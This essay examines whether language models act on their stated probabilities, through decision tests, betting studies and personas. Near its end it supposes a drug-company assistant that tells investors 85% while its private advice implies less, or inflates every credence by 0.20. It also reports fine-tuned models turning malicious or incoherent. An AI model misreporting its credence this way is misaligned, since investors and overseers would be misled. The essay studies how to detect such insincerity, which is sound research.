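Asking more models can improve a forecast, but it can't show whether the assistant relies on the probability of 0.60 it stated. An analyst has to test that by giving the assistant a decision to make.

The traditional test is a bet. Suppose the assistant can accept a bet that gains 2 points if the drug trial succeeds and loses 1 point if it fails. At a credence of 0.60, the bet gains 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.80 points on average. It loses points on average only if the credence is below 1/3. A refusal may therefore show serious doubt, but it may also show caution about losses. If the assistant treats a lost point as more than three times as important as a gained one, it should refuse even at 0.60, because at exactly three times the expected loss equals the expected gain (0.40 × 3 = 0.60 × 2).

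Economists who test people this way usually assume that people want more money. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* assumes very little about a model's preferences. It relies on asking for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, which experimenters can't do with people. Stating the number then can't influence the decision, and the researchers can repeat both questions as often as they like.

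### Does the decision contain information that the number leaves out?

If the assistant bases its decisions on the probability it states, then someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from the decision. Checking this is called the sufficiency test. Suppose the assistant gives 200 trials a probability of exactly 0.60, and in separate conversations advises a client on whether to buy each company's shares. The (made-up) results are:

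| Advice | Trials | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Don't buy | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, but the advice tracks which trials are more likely to succeed, so it must reflect information that the 0.60 leaves out. Forecasting 0.60 for every trial would give an average Brier penalty of 0.24, and using 0.75 and 0.45 instead would lower it by about 9%, to 0.2175.

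Caution can't explain this pattern. A cautious adviser might reject every trial at 0.60, or recommend a few at random, but caution wouldn't help them choose the trials that succeed. The researchers prove that loss aversion and giving small probabilities the wrong weight can't explain it either, as long as the details of the case affect the adviser's choices only through their credence.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. The assistant might favour large companies, whose trials might also succeed more often. The researchers count such a preference as part of the model's belief, because nobody could distinguish the two using only choices and outcomes. Random variation in the stated number can also cause a failure. Suppose the assistant's credence is 0.52 for one trial and 0.68 for another, but it happens to write 0.60 for both. It will recommend the second trial more often, and trials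 like the second will succeed more often, even though the number and advice for each trial come from the same credence.

An assistant that stated random numbers and made random choices would pass the sufficiency test, so the researchers add a monotonicity test. It requires choices to move steadily towards buying as the stated probability rises. This is simple with two options, but with a third, such as waiting for more evidence, the share of "wait" may properly rise and then fall. The researchers therefore give each option a value from 0 to 1 for how much better it turns out if the event happens, and average the values of the choices made at each probability. Here buying has a value of 1, waiting 0.75 and avoiding 0:

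| Stated probability | Buy | Wait | Avoid | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.575 |
| 0.70 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.825 |

The average rises at each step, so these choices pass. The analyst doesn't need to know the values beforehand, because a computer can search for a set that makes the average rise at each step. Choices fail only if the average falls at some step under every possible set of values.

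### Four models on four diagnosis tasks

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases in each. For each case, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

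All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though often only slightly. In 8 of them, knowing the model's decision clearly improved predictions of whether the patient had the condition. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't fix the failures, because recalibration adds no information. Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test, six gave borderline results, and Llama failed it on the fever task.

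The table averages each model's results over the four tasks. The last two columns come from a check in which the researchers told the model they would score its probability by squared error.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error from knowing the decision | Clear passes on monotonicity | Typical change in probability when told about scoring | Variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 of 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
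| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15% | 2 of 4 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Announcing the scoring rule changed the answers of three of the four models no more than asking again did, but it changed Llama's much more. Under squared error, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its credence, so a model that was already doing so would gain nothing by changing its answer. Repeated answers had a typical spread of about 0.10, so noise in the stated numbers could account for some of the failures on the sufficiency test.

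The researchers also checked whether each probability equalled the weighted average of its possible updated values, as Bayes' rule requires. The models usually deviated from this average by more than an ordinary statistical model did, and those that did best on the decision tests weren't necessarily the most consistent. An assistant that gives the drug trial 0.60 when asked directly, but 0.555 when its answers about the parts are combined, may therefore still base its decisions on the 0.60.

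### What passing can't show

The researchers prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities. They point out that passing doesn't rule out deception, because a skilled deceiver can choose actions that fit its false reports.

Even a crude exaggeration can go unnoticed. Suppose the assistant adds 0.20 to every credence, so that it reports 0.40 as 0.60. The inflated numbers carry the same information as the credences and rank the trials in the same order. The assistant's decisions therefore add no information beyond the reported numbers, and still vary steadily with them. An analyst can detect the exaggeration only by knowing how high a probability should be before the assistant acts on it.

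That depends on how bad the assistant considers each kind of error. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing the illness is better than ruling it out whenever 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means any probability above 0.20. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the same four models' choices and stated probabilities to infer which weights on the two errors best explain those choices. A model that starts diagnosing at 0.20 behaves as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm.

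The models' choices fitted such costs fairly well. But all the models had trouble describing the costs their choices implied and adopting different ones when the prompt specified them. A model that ignores an announced bet or penalty may therefore be following its usual priorities, so its behaviour is weak evidence of whether it doubts its stated probability.

This method takes the stated probability as the model's belief, so it can't distinguish exaggeration from caution either. If the model with a threshold of 0.20 began adding 0.20 to its reports, it would appear to act only at 0.40 or above. The analyst would conclude that it treated a missed illness as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, although its priorities had not changed.

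### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat the stated probability as one noisy indicator of a hidden number z, the model's degree of belief. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model gave 16 outputs per case: a numerical probability, two answers on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

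For each decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

L(chance of "yes") = α + β × L(z)

where L is the log-odds, α sets how high z must be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer, and β, which must be positive, sets how sharply the answer changes around that point. If α is 2.77 and β is 4, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 1/3. It says yes 16% of the time when z is 0.25, and 99% of the time when z is 0.60.

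They estimated α and β for each decision from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the model's decisions and used it to predict the probability and ratings, then did the same in the other direction. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly, where 0.5 is chance. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for capable models and much lower for weak ones. Allowing a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. This is the best evidence so far for unity, at least in single yes-or-no matters like these.

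Two outputs will tend to agree if both reflect, for example, that a 70-year-old with diabetes is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old. Smolin and Wilder therefore tested whether their method could also make accurate predictions for types of decisions and domains that they had left out when fitting it. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for the others.

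In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs together, measured as concordance above chance (0.5). For example, if the other outputs together predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone manages 0.87, its share is 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. An analyst therefore loses little by just asking one of these models for a probability. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide to their decisions.

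Smolin and Wilder also ran the sufficiency test with z in place of the stated probability. In capable models, the decisions added little information about the true outcome beyond what z provided, and violations averaged below 5% on their measure. This fits the idea that noise in single stated numbers caused some of the earlier failures. However, they inferred z from all 16 outputs, including the decision they were testing, which makes this version easier to pass.

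### The same choice as a threshold, a cost and a bet

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. A bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't is worth taking when rz is greater than 1 − z, so the threshold is

t = 1 / (r + 1)

The same threshold applies when a missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm. The researchers could therefore put each choice to the model in three ways:

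| Threshold: act if the probability is at least | Cost: a missed case is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Bet: points gained, against 1 point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

A model that weighs gains and losses equally should switch from no to yes at the same value of z in all three versions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to doing so. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that this difference could be risk aversion and take no position on whether it is irrational.

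These results help interpret cases where a model gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1. If the model is weak, the refusal may reflect how it handles bets more than what it believes. A strong model usually treats the three versions alike, so its refusal would be better evidence that something is wrong with the 60%.

### Experiments in which models ignored their own confidence

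Other researchers have found that models act against their stated confidence much more often. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. The models stated their confidence about future events listed on Metaculus, then saw the market's probability and bet from a balance of $100.

The right bet depends on the gap between the model's credence p and the price m of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose the assistant's credence in the drug trial is 0.60 and the ticket costs $0.45. To make the most money on average, it should bet the whole $100 on success. To maximise the average logarithm of its final balance, which penalises heavy losses more, it should bet the fraction

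(p − m) / (1 − m) = 0.15 / 0.55 = 0.27

or about $27. Pal and colleagues tried both goals. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. On the real questions, no model chose the side that its confidence implied more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually chose the wrong side. Yet each model tended to pick the same side under both goals, so the bets weren't random.

These are mistakes even if seeing the price changed the model's credence. A model that moves its credence from 0.60 part of the way towards a price of $0.45 should still bet on success, but bet a smaller amount. Some models, though, may have ignored the price and bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely. If the ticket costs $0.75, a model with a credence of 0.60 should bet on failure, because success is overpriced. But the prompt told the models to bet in line with their beliefs, which a model might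 take as a reason to bet on success. The coin test couldn't reveal this misunderstanding, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

Pal and colleagues also let the models search for answers to trivia questions, but only if they were unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, though the relationship was only moderate, and some models didn't show it. In another experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. Models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended ones they were less sure of. Asking open models to state their confidence at the end of their answers made them more consistent, perhaps because the number was in their context when they were challenged.

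Well-calibrated models didn't always behave consistently. Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task accuracy but only 0.17 with calibration, though these figures are imprecise because they come from only seven models. Pal and colleagues think two explanations may both be partly right: the usual methods measure confidence badly, and models may have no fixed inner confidence to measure.

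Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models a simpler choice. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. A model with confidence c should answer only if c − (1 − c)λ is at least zero, which means

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.91, so a model that is 80% confident loses 1.2 points on average by answering. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models hardly ever declined to answer, even on a set of exam questions they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

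The table shows scores for four of the ten models on those exam questions, scaled by the size of the penalty and averaged over penalties of 10 and above. For the last column, the researchers ignored the model's decision and applied the formula to its stated confidence.

| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit the confidence | Score with the model's decisions | Score with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
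| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The formula improved the scores of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained useful information that their decisions did not reflect. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most consistent decisions of the ten, but its stated confidence was often so inflated that answering seemed justified, and it still had the worst score when the researchers applied the formula. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real credence might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

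### Why the results conflict

The studies measure different things, because a model's decisions can depend reliably on its confidence without taking account of the penalty it was told to consider. A model that answers whenever its confidence is above 0.30, whatever the penalty, would do very well on Smolin and Wilder's measure of concordance, because its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly. But if it had confidences of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 in five answers and faced a penalty of 10, it should give only the last answer. It would give the last four, so Wang and colleagues would count just two of its five decisions as correct.

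The thresholds also differed. In Smolin and Wilder's matched decisions, models had to act on probabilities of 5% to 33%. Under the penalties that caused the most trouble in Wang and colleagues' study, models had to answer only if they were at least 91% sure. Developers train assistants to answer questions, so declining to answer may be harder for a model than recommending a test for kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder's results don't show that their strongest models would decline often enough.

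Newer and stronger models do better, particularly when they can reason. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models tables of past cases from which they could work out the correct probability for a new one. In separate conversations, the models made nine decisions about each new case, with costs that put the threshold at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The researchers then checked how often GPT-5.5's decisions matched the probability it had stated:

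| Set-up | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and decision in separate conversations | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| Decision after the probability, in the same conversation | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Model receives only the probability and the costs | 87.7% | 100% |

Even 87% is less impressive than it looks, because many of the decisions are easy. A model that states 0.60 doesn't need much precision to say yes at a threshold of 0.1 and no at 0.9. In the last row, GPT-5.5 without reasoning often chose wrongly even when it had the probability in front of it, so many of its errors probably came from misapplying the costs. With reasoning it applied them perfectly, and the few mismatches between separate conversations probably arose because it reached different probabilities in each.

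Sun and colleagues also checked whether each case had a single switching point, with the model saying yes at every threshold below it and no at every threshold above. If a model switches back and forth, no single probability could explain its decisions. On the hardest tables, GPT-5.5 had a single switching point in every case with reasoning and in 84% of cases without it. Llama 4 with reasoning had one in 56% of cases, down from 100% on the simplest tables.

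On harder tasks, models can fail to act on their beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They used a probe to read each model's estimate of that strategy from its activations, then calculated the best reply to the estimated strategy. In about 95% of games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play. The models also failed to make full use of the estimates they stated in words. However, they had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, and they tended to favour particular letters.

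Pal and colleagues tested older models, and their betting task required comparing a credence with a price. These two differences probably explain much of the gap between their results and those of Smolin and Wilder. They explain less of the results of Wang and colleagues, who included several reasoning models. Those results are more likely due to the models' habit of answering rather than abstaining, and to difficulty in adopting a prompt's account of how bad each error is, which Yamin and colleagues found with diagnosis.

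### Training the number without the decision

Training a model to state better probabilities doesn't guarantee that it will act on them. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict hail from weather reports, and measured the excess loss from its decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it only on probabilities made its stated probabilities much more accurate. If its decisions had followed from these probabilities, the excess loss would have fallen by 0.125. When the model decided in a separate conversation, the excess loss fell by only 0.024, and its decisions matched its stated probabilities less often than before training. When it had just stated the probability in the same conversation, the excess loss fell by 0.111.

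Training on decisions alone had the opposite effect, reducing the model's decision loss by 0.184 but hardly improving its stated probabilities. The model had apparently learned when to issue a hail warning without learning to report how likely hail was.

Training with a scoring rule seems to have improved the hail model's stated probabilities without making its credences much more accurate. If its credences had improved too, its separate decisions should have become better, and they mostly didn't. Larger models' decisions may match their stated probabilities more closely, but a developer who trains an assistant to state calibrated probabilities should test its decisions as well.

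### Testing the drug company's assistant

An analyst can look for the odds at which the assistant switches between accepting and refusing a bet on a single trial, much as with the betting wheel. A bet that gains g points if the trial succeeds and loses l points if it fails is worth taking when the credence is above l / (g + l). An even bet tests whether the credence is above 0.50, gaining 1 point or losing 2 tests 0.67, and gaining 1 or losing 3 tests 0.75. The analyst should present each choice as a bet, as a penalty and as an explicit threshold, in separate conversations and several times each.

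If the assistant says yes at 0.50 and no at 0.67 in all three versions, its decisions fit the stated 0.60. If it refuses only the even bet, it is probably cautious about betting. If it says no at 0.50 in every version, it is acting as if the trial were less likely to succeed than it said. Caution could still explain this, but only if it also affected the plain instruction to act when the probability is at least 50%, where the assistant has no losses to weigh.

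An investor doesn't need to settle this question. Applying the formula to the models' stated confidence led to better decisions than the models made themselves, so the investor should ask the assistant for a probability rather than whether to buy, and compare it with the 0.70 needed to make the shares worth buying.

A regulator can learn more from decisions the assistant helps the company make. Suppose the company asks it, before each trial reports, whether to build a factory, and building is worthwhile only if the trial's chance of success is above 70%. The assistant tells investors the chance is 85% but advises the company not to build. One case proves little, because the company may have told the assistant to be careful with money. But the regulator can collect finished trials for which the assistant told investors 85%. If the trials where it advised building succeeded more often than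 those where it advised against it, its advice to the company contained information that investors didn't get.

That comparison would miss an assistant that adds 0.20 to every number it gives investors. The regulator could catch it by checking the stated probability at which it starts to recommend building, which would be 0.90 instead of 0.70. Both checks assume that the assistant has the same credence when it advises the company as when it talks to investors.

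## Whose credence is it: the model's, the conversation's or the persona's?

The assistant that advises the drug company and the one that talks to investors may run on the same weights, the numbers that training produced. But they have different instructions, and neither has access to the other's conversation. If one acts on a credence of 0.60 and the other states 0.85, a regulator has to know whether the two count as a single believer before accusing anyone of insincerity.

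### Candidates for the believer

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who chat with a model are dealing with something that has "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense. He then asks what it is that has them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, add two candidates based on personas to the ones he considers:

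| Candidate | Two answers come from one believer if |
|---|---|
| Model | the same weights produced them |
| Virtual instance | the same weights produced them in the same conversation |
| Thread | they belong to the same conversation, even if the company switched models partway through |
| Instance-persona | the same weights produced them in the same conversation, with the same persona active |
| Model-persona | the same weights produced them with the same persona active, in any conversation |

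A particular computer is a poor candidate for the holder of the credence, because companies may spread one conversation over machines in several cities and run many conversations on one machine.

Most of what the assistant knows about drugs came from training and is available in every conversation, which is a reason to attribute the credence to the model. Chalmers objects that the weights don't change during a conversation, and that the same weights behave very differently in different contexts. If a user pastes in a worrying safety report, the credence in that conversation should fall, but the weights stay the same.

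Chalmers prefers the thread, because it lasts as long as the conversation does. Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is better supported. As a model reads and writes, it stores activations for each token and uses them later. These can include plans it hasn't yet written down, such as which word will complete a rhyme. Some services switch models mid-conversation, for example between a standard model and a reasoning one. The new model receives only the text and may choose a different rhyme. On this view, if the switch comes after the assistant gives its 0.60, that number and the advice that follows could come from different believers.

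Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable character, with fairly coherent beliefs and values, that a model can return to. The helpful assistant is the clearest example. Another is "Aura", their label (borrowed from Chalmers) for a character that claims to be conscious and that long conversations can bring out. In a small experiment, they gave Qwen 3 32B an Aura conversation and altered the stored activations for the model's own earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the altered ones, although the text of the conversation was the same. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona is partly an internal state that carries over from one reply to the next.

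If a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, has one believer changed or has another taken over? Phineas Gage was a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe, yet people still count him as one man. Defenders of the virtual instance can say that the conversation likewise remains one believer. Defenders of the instance-persona reply that Gage kept the same body, while a conversation has nothing similar to unify it. But they have to accept that Aura begins to exist with access to another believer's earlier thoughts.

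The model-persona view fits the reaction of a user who loses an account, gets the same model to produce Aura again, and feels that an old friend is back. Its weakness is that the instances share no memories. If one investor shows the assistant a leaked safety report and another shows it a favorable press release, a single believer might hold credences of 0.40 and 0.70 in the trial at the same moment. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the believer's branches have had different experiences, much as a person believes different things at different times. That is coherent, but an analyst who asks for this believer's credence then has to specify a branch.

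They do not choose between the virtual instance and the two persona views. An analyst can also make progress without choosing, by measuring how well answers agree within and across conversations.

### One case, several lines of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured this by branching. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about cases, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, without asking for a number. They used 30 cases in each of three domains. For each case, they sampled five lines of reasoning from each model, then asked for a probability five times after each one. This gave 750 answers per model and domain.

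They summarised the answers with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation within a case that comes from which line of reasoning the model followed:

ICC = (variance between lines) / (variance between lines + variance within lines)

It is 0 if the line of reasoning makes no difference to the answer and 1 if it fully determines the answer. Suppose an analyst does the same for the drug trial, with three lines of reasoning:

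| The reasoning dwells on | Five answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The phase 2 result | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both sides equally | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Safety problems | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.50 |

The answers within each line have a variance of 0.00625. The three averages have a variance of 0.01, but chance alone would produce a variance of 0.00625/5 = 0.00125 between averages of five answers. That leaves 0.00875 for the reasoning itself, so the ICC is 0.00875/0.015 = 0.58.

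In the experiment the ICC was typically around 0.5, so about half the variation in a model's answers to one case came from which line of reasoning it happened to follow. Some of the other half may also come from reasoning, because the standard prompt asks the model to reason before giving a probability. The ICC measures only a share of the variation, so it doesn't show whether the variation was large enough to matter.

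This could be ordinary thinking. A specialist might arrive at a credence of 0.70 if she spends the morning with the phase 2 data, and 0.50 if she spends it with the safety reports. Either way, she has an opinion, which she formed by thinking. On this interpretation, each instance of the model has its own credence, formed by its own line of reasoning.

The differing answers could also reflect instability. All the lines of reasoning started from the same facts and added no new ones, so a model that weighed all the information it had should have given about the same answer each time. An analyst could test for this by presenting two opposing lines in new conversations, in both orders. If the answers converge, the original lines were probably just incomplete, but if the answer depends on which line comes first, the model is better described as unstable.

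Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's answers after one line of reasoning predict its answers after another line on the same case. The answers usually did, though answers after the same line generally predicted better, sometimes much better. Smolin and Wilder take this to mean that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. But here too, some of the agreement comes from certain patients being at obviously higher risk, which weakens the evidence.

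An analyst can estimate the model's long-run average more accurately by restarting the reasoning before each answer. With the variances in the example, the average of five answers is typically off by 0.10 if they all follow a single line of reasoning, and by 0.055 if each follows its own.

### When answers conflict outright

A model that says 0.50 after one line of reasoning and 0.70 after another is inconsistent only in a mild sense. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, looked for something worse, which is answers that no single agent could sincerely stand behind. They put 175 questions to each model 20 times, and another model sorted the 20 answers into groups that contradicted one another. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the effective number of positions is

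e^H, where H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Twenty compatible answers count as 1 position, an even split between two groups counts as 2, and nineteen compatible answers plus one that conflicts with them count as 1.22.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow material were much less consistent. One that had learned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible accounts, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same account every time. Another version had learned harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, and earlier work reported that it took on Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked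 who it was, so it seems to have learned Hitler as a topic more than as an identity.

The ordinary models' good scores don't show that their forecasts are stable. Graham and colleagues deliberately chose questions with little room for doubt, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, whereas a forecast of a drug trial leaves plenty. They also say that a good (low) score doesn't guarantee that a model is coherent. Some of the poor scores may also reflect reduced ability, since the insecure-code version's accuracy on a maths test had fallen from 94% to 78%.

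They also asked 20 questions, mostly about facts, and framed each in three ways, for example as coming from a user who hopes the answer is yes or from one who hopes it is no. Every ordinary model kept to one position on at least 17 of the questions. When a model's answers did vary, most of the variation appeared within a single framing, so the framing wasn't the main cause.

A drug company that fine-tunes an assistant on a narrow set of its own documents could end up with a model that has no settled position to elicit. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored coherence in two models that Graham and colleagues had trained on politically slanted economics, though they tried this only a few times. An analyst can quickly check for the problem by asking the assistant the same clear-cut questions twenty times before asking it about the trial.

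### A choice that isn't written down

The guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* tests whether a model can stick to a choice throughout a conversation when that choice isn't in the text. The model had to secretly pick one of ten numbers or ten things. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had picked. The original conversation continued without that question.

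The target changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o changed its target on 43% of turns when the target was a number and 23% when it was a thing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed it on every turn with numbers but on only 12% with things. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for most models without reasoning, so random sampling can't explain their changes. Models that reason first were steadier in some games and less steady in others. The models kept to a target much better when it appeared in the text.

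These models are old, and they may never have picked anything. A model has to store an arbitrary choice somewhere, but it can work out a credence about a drug again from the same knowledge whenever someone asks. So the game doesn't show that factual credences drift. It does mean that an analyst should have the assistant write down its probability before revealing the share price, instead of asking it to settle on one privately.

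### What a persona does to factual credences

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that telling a model in the prompt that it was "confident" or "cautious" made very little difference to its stated confidence. Roles that imply a level of knowledge have more effect. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B were overconfident when given expert roles and underconfident when given lay ones, while their accuracy stayed about the same. An analyst who asks for the view of "a leading cardiologist" may therefore get a more confident answer that is no more accurate. *Principled Personas* (2025) also reports that personas unrelated to the task often made models perform worse.

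Stated numbers don't show whether the role has changed what the model takes to be true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this with characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims we now reject, for example that light travels through an invisible "luminiferous aether". They used probes to read how true such claims looked to the model, on a scale where 0 is its average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones. They also had the model assert each claim, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

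| Method | Shift in the probe's reading | Stood by the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% |
| Training on a narrow bad habit that made the model malicious in general | +0.28 | 56% |

The malicious model was tested on different falsehoods, and the +0.28 comes from those that denied or praised historical atrocities. Naming the character in a prompt also changed the model's answers but had little effect on the probe's readings. The lightly trained models often withdrew a claim while staying in character, and they stood by true statements from the character's era 65% of the time. They seem to have been portraying Darwin's beliefs more than holding them, though that interpretation is harder to defend after deeper training.

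A long conversation can have a stronger effect than a prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a prewritten conversation in which the model's turns praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the model calling itself a god. Afterwards, a probe for factual answers ranked the false answers about chakras above the true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, but its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's readings on that topic swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction presented as the model's own writing and plainly labelled as a story had much less effect.

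Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge hadn't changed. The speed of the swings supports this. But this doesn't much help someone using a probe to check the assistant's honesty, because the probe's readings would change with the role too.

The two studies used different models, probes and roles, so their results don't directly conflict. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the readings that flipped were about the conversation's topic, such as chakras, while readings for general facts mostly held up. If an assistant has been promoting an unfinished drug trial for an hour, the trial is the conversation's topic, so readings about it may flip too. A one-line instruction to act as a salesman may leave the model's credence unchanged, but an analyst shouldn't assume the same after a long sales conversation.

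### Its own view or someone else's

When an assistant playing a salesman says 0.80, it may be reporting a credence or acting the part. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views. A realist holds that the model has the persona's mental states, a simulationist that it simulates the persona, and a fictionalist that it produces a fictional character. The paper defends fictionalism even for the default assistant. The model has a role even when the prompt doesn't assign one, and what people call the model's own view is normally the view of the assistant that training produced.

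An analyst can still test whether a role affects the answer by asking for the probability in the salesman's conversation, asking again after telling the model to drop the role, and comparing both answers with one from a fresh conversation. If the figures are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60, the model gave the first as part of playing the salesman. If the second figure is also 0.80, the conversation has either changed the model's credence or made it less likely to contradict its earlier answer. Asking the model to make a decision with real consequences may help distinguish the two.

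Careful wording avoids some of this ambiguity. "What probability would a hopeful salesman give?" asks for a prediction about salesmen, and 0.80 may be the right answer. "You are a salesman. How likely is the trial to succeed?" could be a request for the same kind of prediction or for a forecast of the trial itself, so the answer is hard to interpret.

### How different are people?

Much of this differs from human behaviour only in degree. People reach different conclusions depending on what comes to mind, and, as Smolin and Wilder point out, they contradict themselves. An actor who plays a salesman for a year may come to think better of the product.

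Other differences between a specialist and an assistant are differences of kind. An analyst can return an assistant to the point before it started reasoning and have it work through the question again, which is impossible with a specialist. An assistant can also hold a thousand conversations at once and reach different views in them, with no contact between them. If a specialist says 0.75 when asked outright and 0.60 with the betting wheel, the analyst can show her both answers, and she can settle on one figure and remember it the next day. Two conversations with an assistant can't be reconciled this way. Pasting both answers into a third conversation produces a third answer and leaves the first two unchanged. Some assistants carry notes from one conversation to the next, which narrows the gap, but only for what the notes contain.

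### Saying whose credence it is

"The assistant gives the drug trial a 0.60 chance" leaves out much of what a reader needs. The record should also name the model version and its settings, the full prompt, any persona, and the reasoning that came before the number. It might read: "June version, temperature 1, default assistant, prompt attached; average of 20 answers, each after fresh reasoning, 0.60, standard deviation 0.12." This describes how one set-up tends to answer. If the analyst wants to know what the assistant believed when it advised a particular client, the record must cover that conversation alone, including the assistant's reasoning if the company has kept it.

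The same distinction matters to the regulator with two conflicting figures. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.12, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.17. The assistant could then tell an investor 0.85 in one conversation and the company 0.60 in another by chance, with each instance sincerely reporting the conclusion it reached. If the averages over 20 conversations of each kind are still 0.25 apart, the gap is more than six standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Something in the training, the instructions or the information supplied makes the assistant answer investors differently. The regulator can ask the company what it is without first deciding whether the credence belongs to the model, the conversation or the persona.
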